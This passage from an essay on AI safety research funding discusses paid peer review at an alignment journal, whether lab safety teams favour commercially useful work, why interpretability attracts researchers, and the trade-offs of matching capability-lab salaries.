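The organisers expect problems with paying reviewers. Editors might favour their friends when they decide which reviews are excellent, reviewers might suspect that they will earn more for praise than for criticism, and other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to take charitable money for themselves. Many government scientists, including those at UK AISI, may not accept payment, so the journal would let reviewers give the money to a charity. The journal will change or drop the payments if they have bad effects.

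An earlier trial at the ODYSSEY conference offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary, which came to about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but answered the authors' replies slowly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this if the reviewers thought the money was mainly for the first report. The organisers caution that the conference's deadlines could also explain it.

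The Alignment Journal now accepts submissions and pays its reviewers, with a bonus for speed. Four of the papers on its list for review needed nine reviewers in total and had three. This only hints that payment alone is not enough to find experts, since editors may still have been looking. The journal's public summaries may do more for parity than the payments. Unlike an acceptance alone, they explain to universities and funders outside the field why a result matters.

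### Whether labs prefer safety work that helps their products

Some outside researchers believe that safety teams at most labs exist mainly to reassure the public and to stop models disobeying in ways that make them less useful. Others say this is very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI. They say much depends on how good a team is at finding valuable work that the company will not resist. Sometimes the company's interests coincide with the safety team's. For example, no company wants its model to help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

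A more careful version of the criticism is that companies can steer researchers toward commercial work without ordering them to do it. A team whose method goes into a product gets more support, and its members may come to believe that the method matters more for safety than it does. One researcher who accepts much of this criticism guesses that direct commercial value accounts for less than half of the funding for lab teams that work on preventing an AI takeover. Companies may provide the rest because the work attracts staff and makes them look responsible to regulators, or because their leaders expect to need it later.

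Nobody in this dispute has measured how projects get approved. Anthropic's 6% figure cannot settle it because it excludes work that serves safety and capabilities equally, which is the work in dispute. A lab could publish the share of computing power spent on such work separately. If safety researchers could easily get computing power for this work but struggled to get it for other safety projects, they would have parity only as long as they chose subjects the company could sell.

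### Why so many people choose interpretability

Interpretability has become one of the most popular areas of alignment research. One explanation is that understanding a network may help companies build stronger models, so they fund the work, and the funding attracts researchers.

Critics reply that interpretability has not yet produced any major capability gain that would not have happened otherwise. They point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from thinking about how to spread calculations across many chips, and that the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its training data came from correcting a mistake in an earlier method. Defenders of the first view answer that interpretability's influence may be real but hard to trace to any particular result, like that of a good textbook. The critics accept that interpretability might become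 useful for capability as it improves.

They think interpretability is popular for a simpler reason. It offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and academics find it easy to understand. Much of the rest of alignment offers vague problems and slow feedback, which people find demoralising.

Another explanation is that young researchers who study the inside of neural networks learn skills that machine-learning employers pay for, so their time is not wasted if they leave alignment. Supporters of this view think that labs also like to hire these researchers, because the labs know how to judge their work and may later move them to capability research. Others doubt that Google DeepMind hires anyone for that reason, and suggest that people who already know machine learning may instead be choosing the part of alignment that suits them.

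The career explanation matters for parity even if labs don't plan around it. Transferable skills make it less risky to try alignment, because a researcher can always return to a well-paid job, but they also make it easier to leave. A funder could find out which effect is larger by tracking its trainees for several years. Under both explanations, a prize for results that others can check will draw people to interpretability, whether they want quick feedback or a good record for their next job. Researchers working on vaguer problems will need other support, such as a long grant.

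### One researcher's choice and the size of the field

Individual safety researchers can earn as much as capability researchers while their field remains much smaller. If METR matched OpenAI's pay, a person with offers from both would give up no pay by choosing METR, but METR would still have 35 staff and OpenAI about 4,000. A field can also receive much more money while its members still earn far less than they could elsewhere.

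A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between these goals. With $1 billion, it could employ about 1,000 people for a year at METR's top salary and spend nearly as much again on computing power and other costs. If it paid each person $2.19 million, it could employ about 460, with nothing left for the computing power they need to run experiments. Full parity in pay could therefore leave researchers with fewer resources.

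Raising pay to attract researchers is also expensive because existing staff may need the same raise. Suppose a safety organisation pays 20 researchers $500,000 each and must offer $700,000 to attract five more. If it pays everyone equally, its annual wage bill rises from $10 million to $17.5 million, or $1.5 million for each new person. If the five come from another safety organisation, the field gains nobody. If they come from a lab and the lab wins them back by raising its own pay, the organisation spends $14 million a year on its original 20 researchers. Labs can afford to keep raising pay for longer than philanthropists can. A funder may therefore do better by offering things that labs find hard to copy, such as freedom to publish, a free choice of subject and a job that does not depend on selling the next model.
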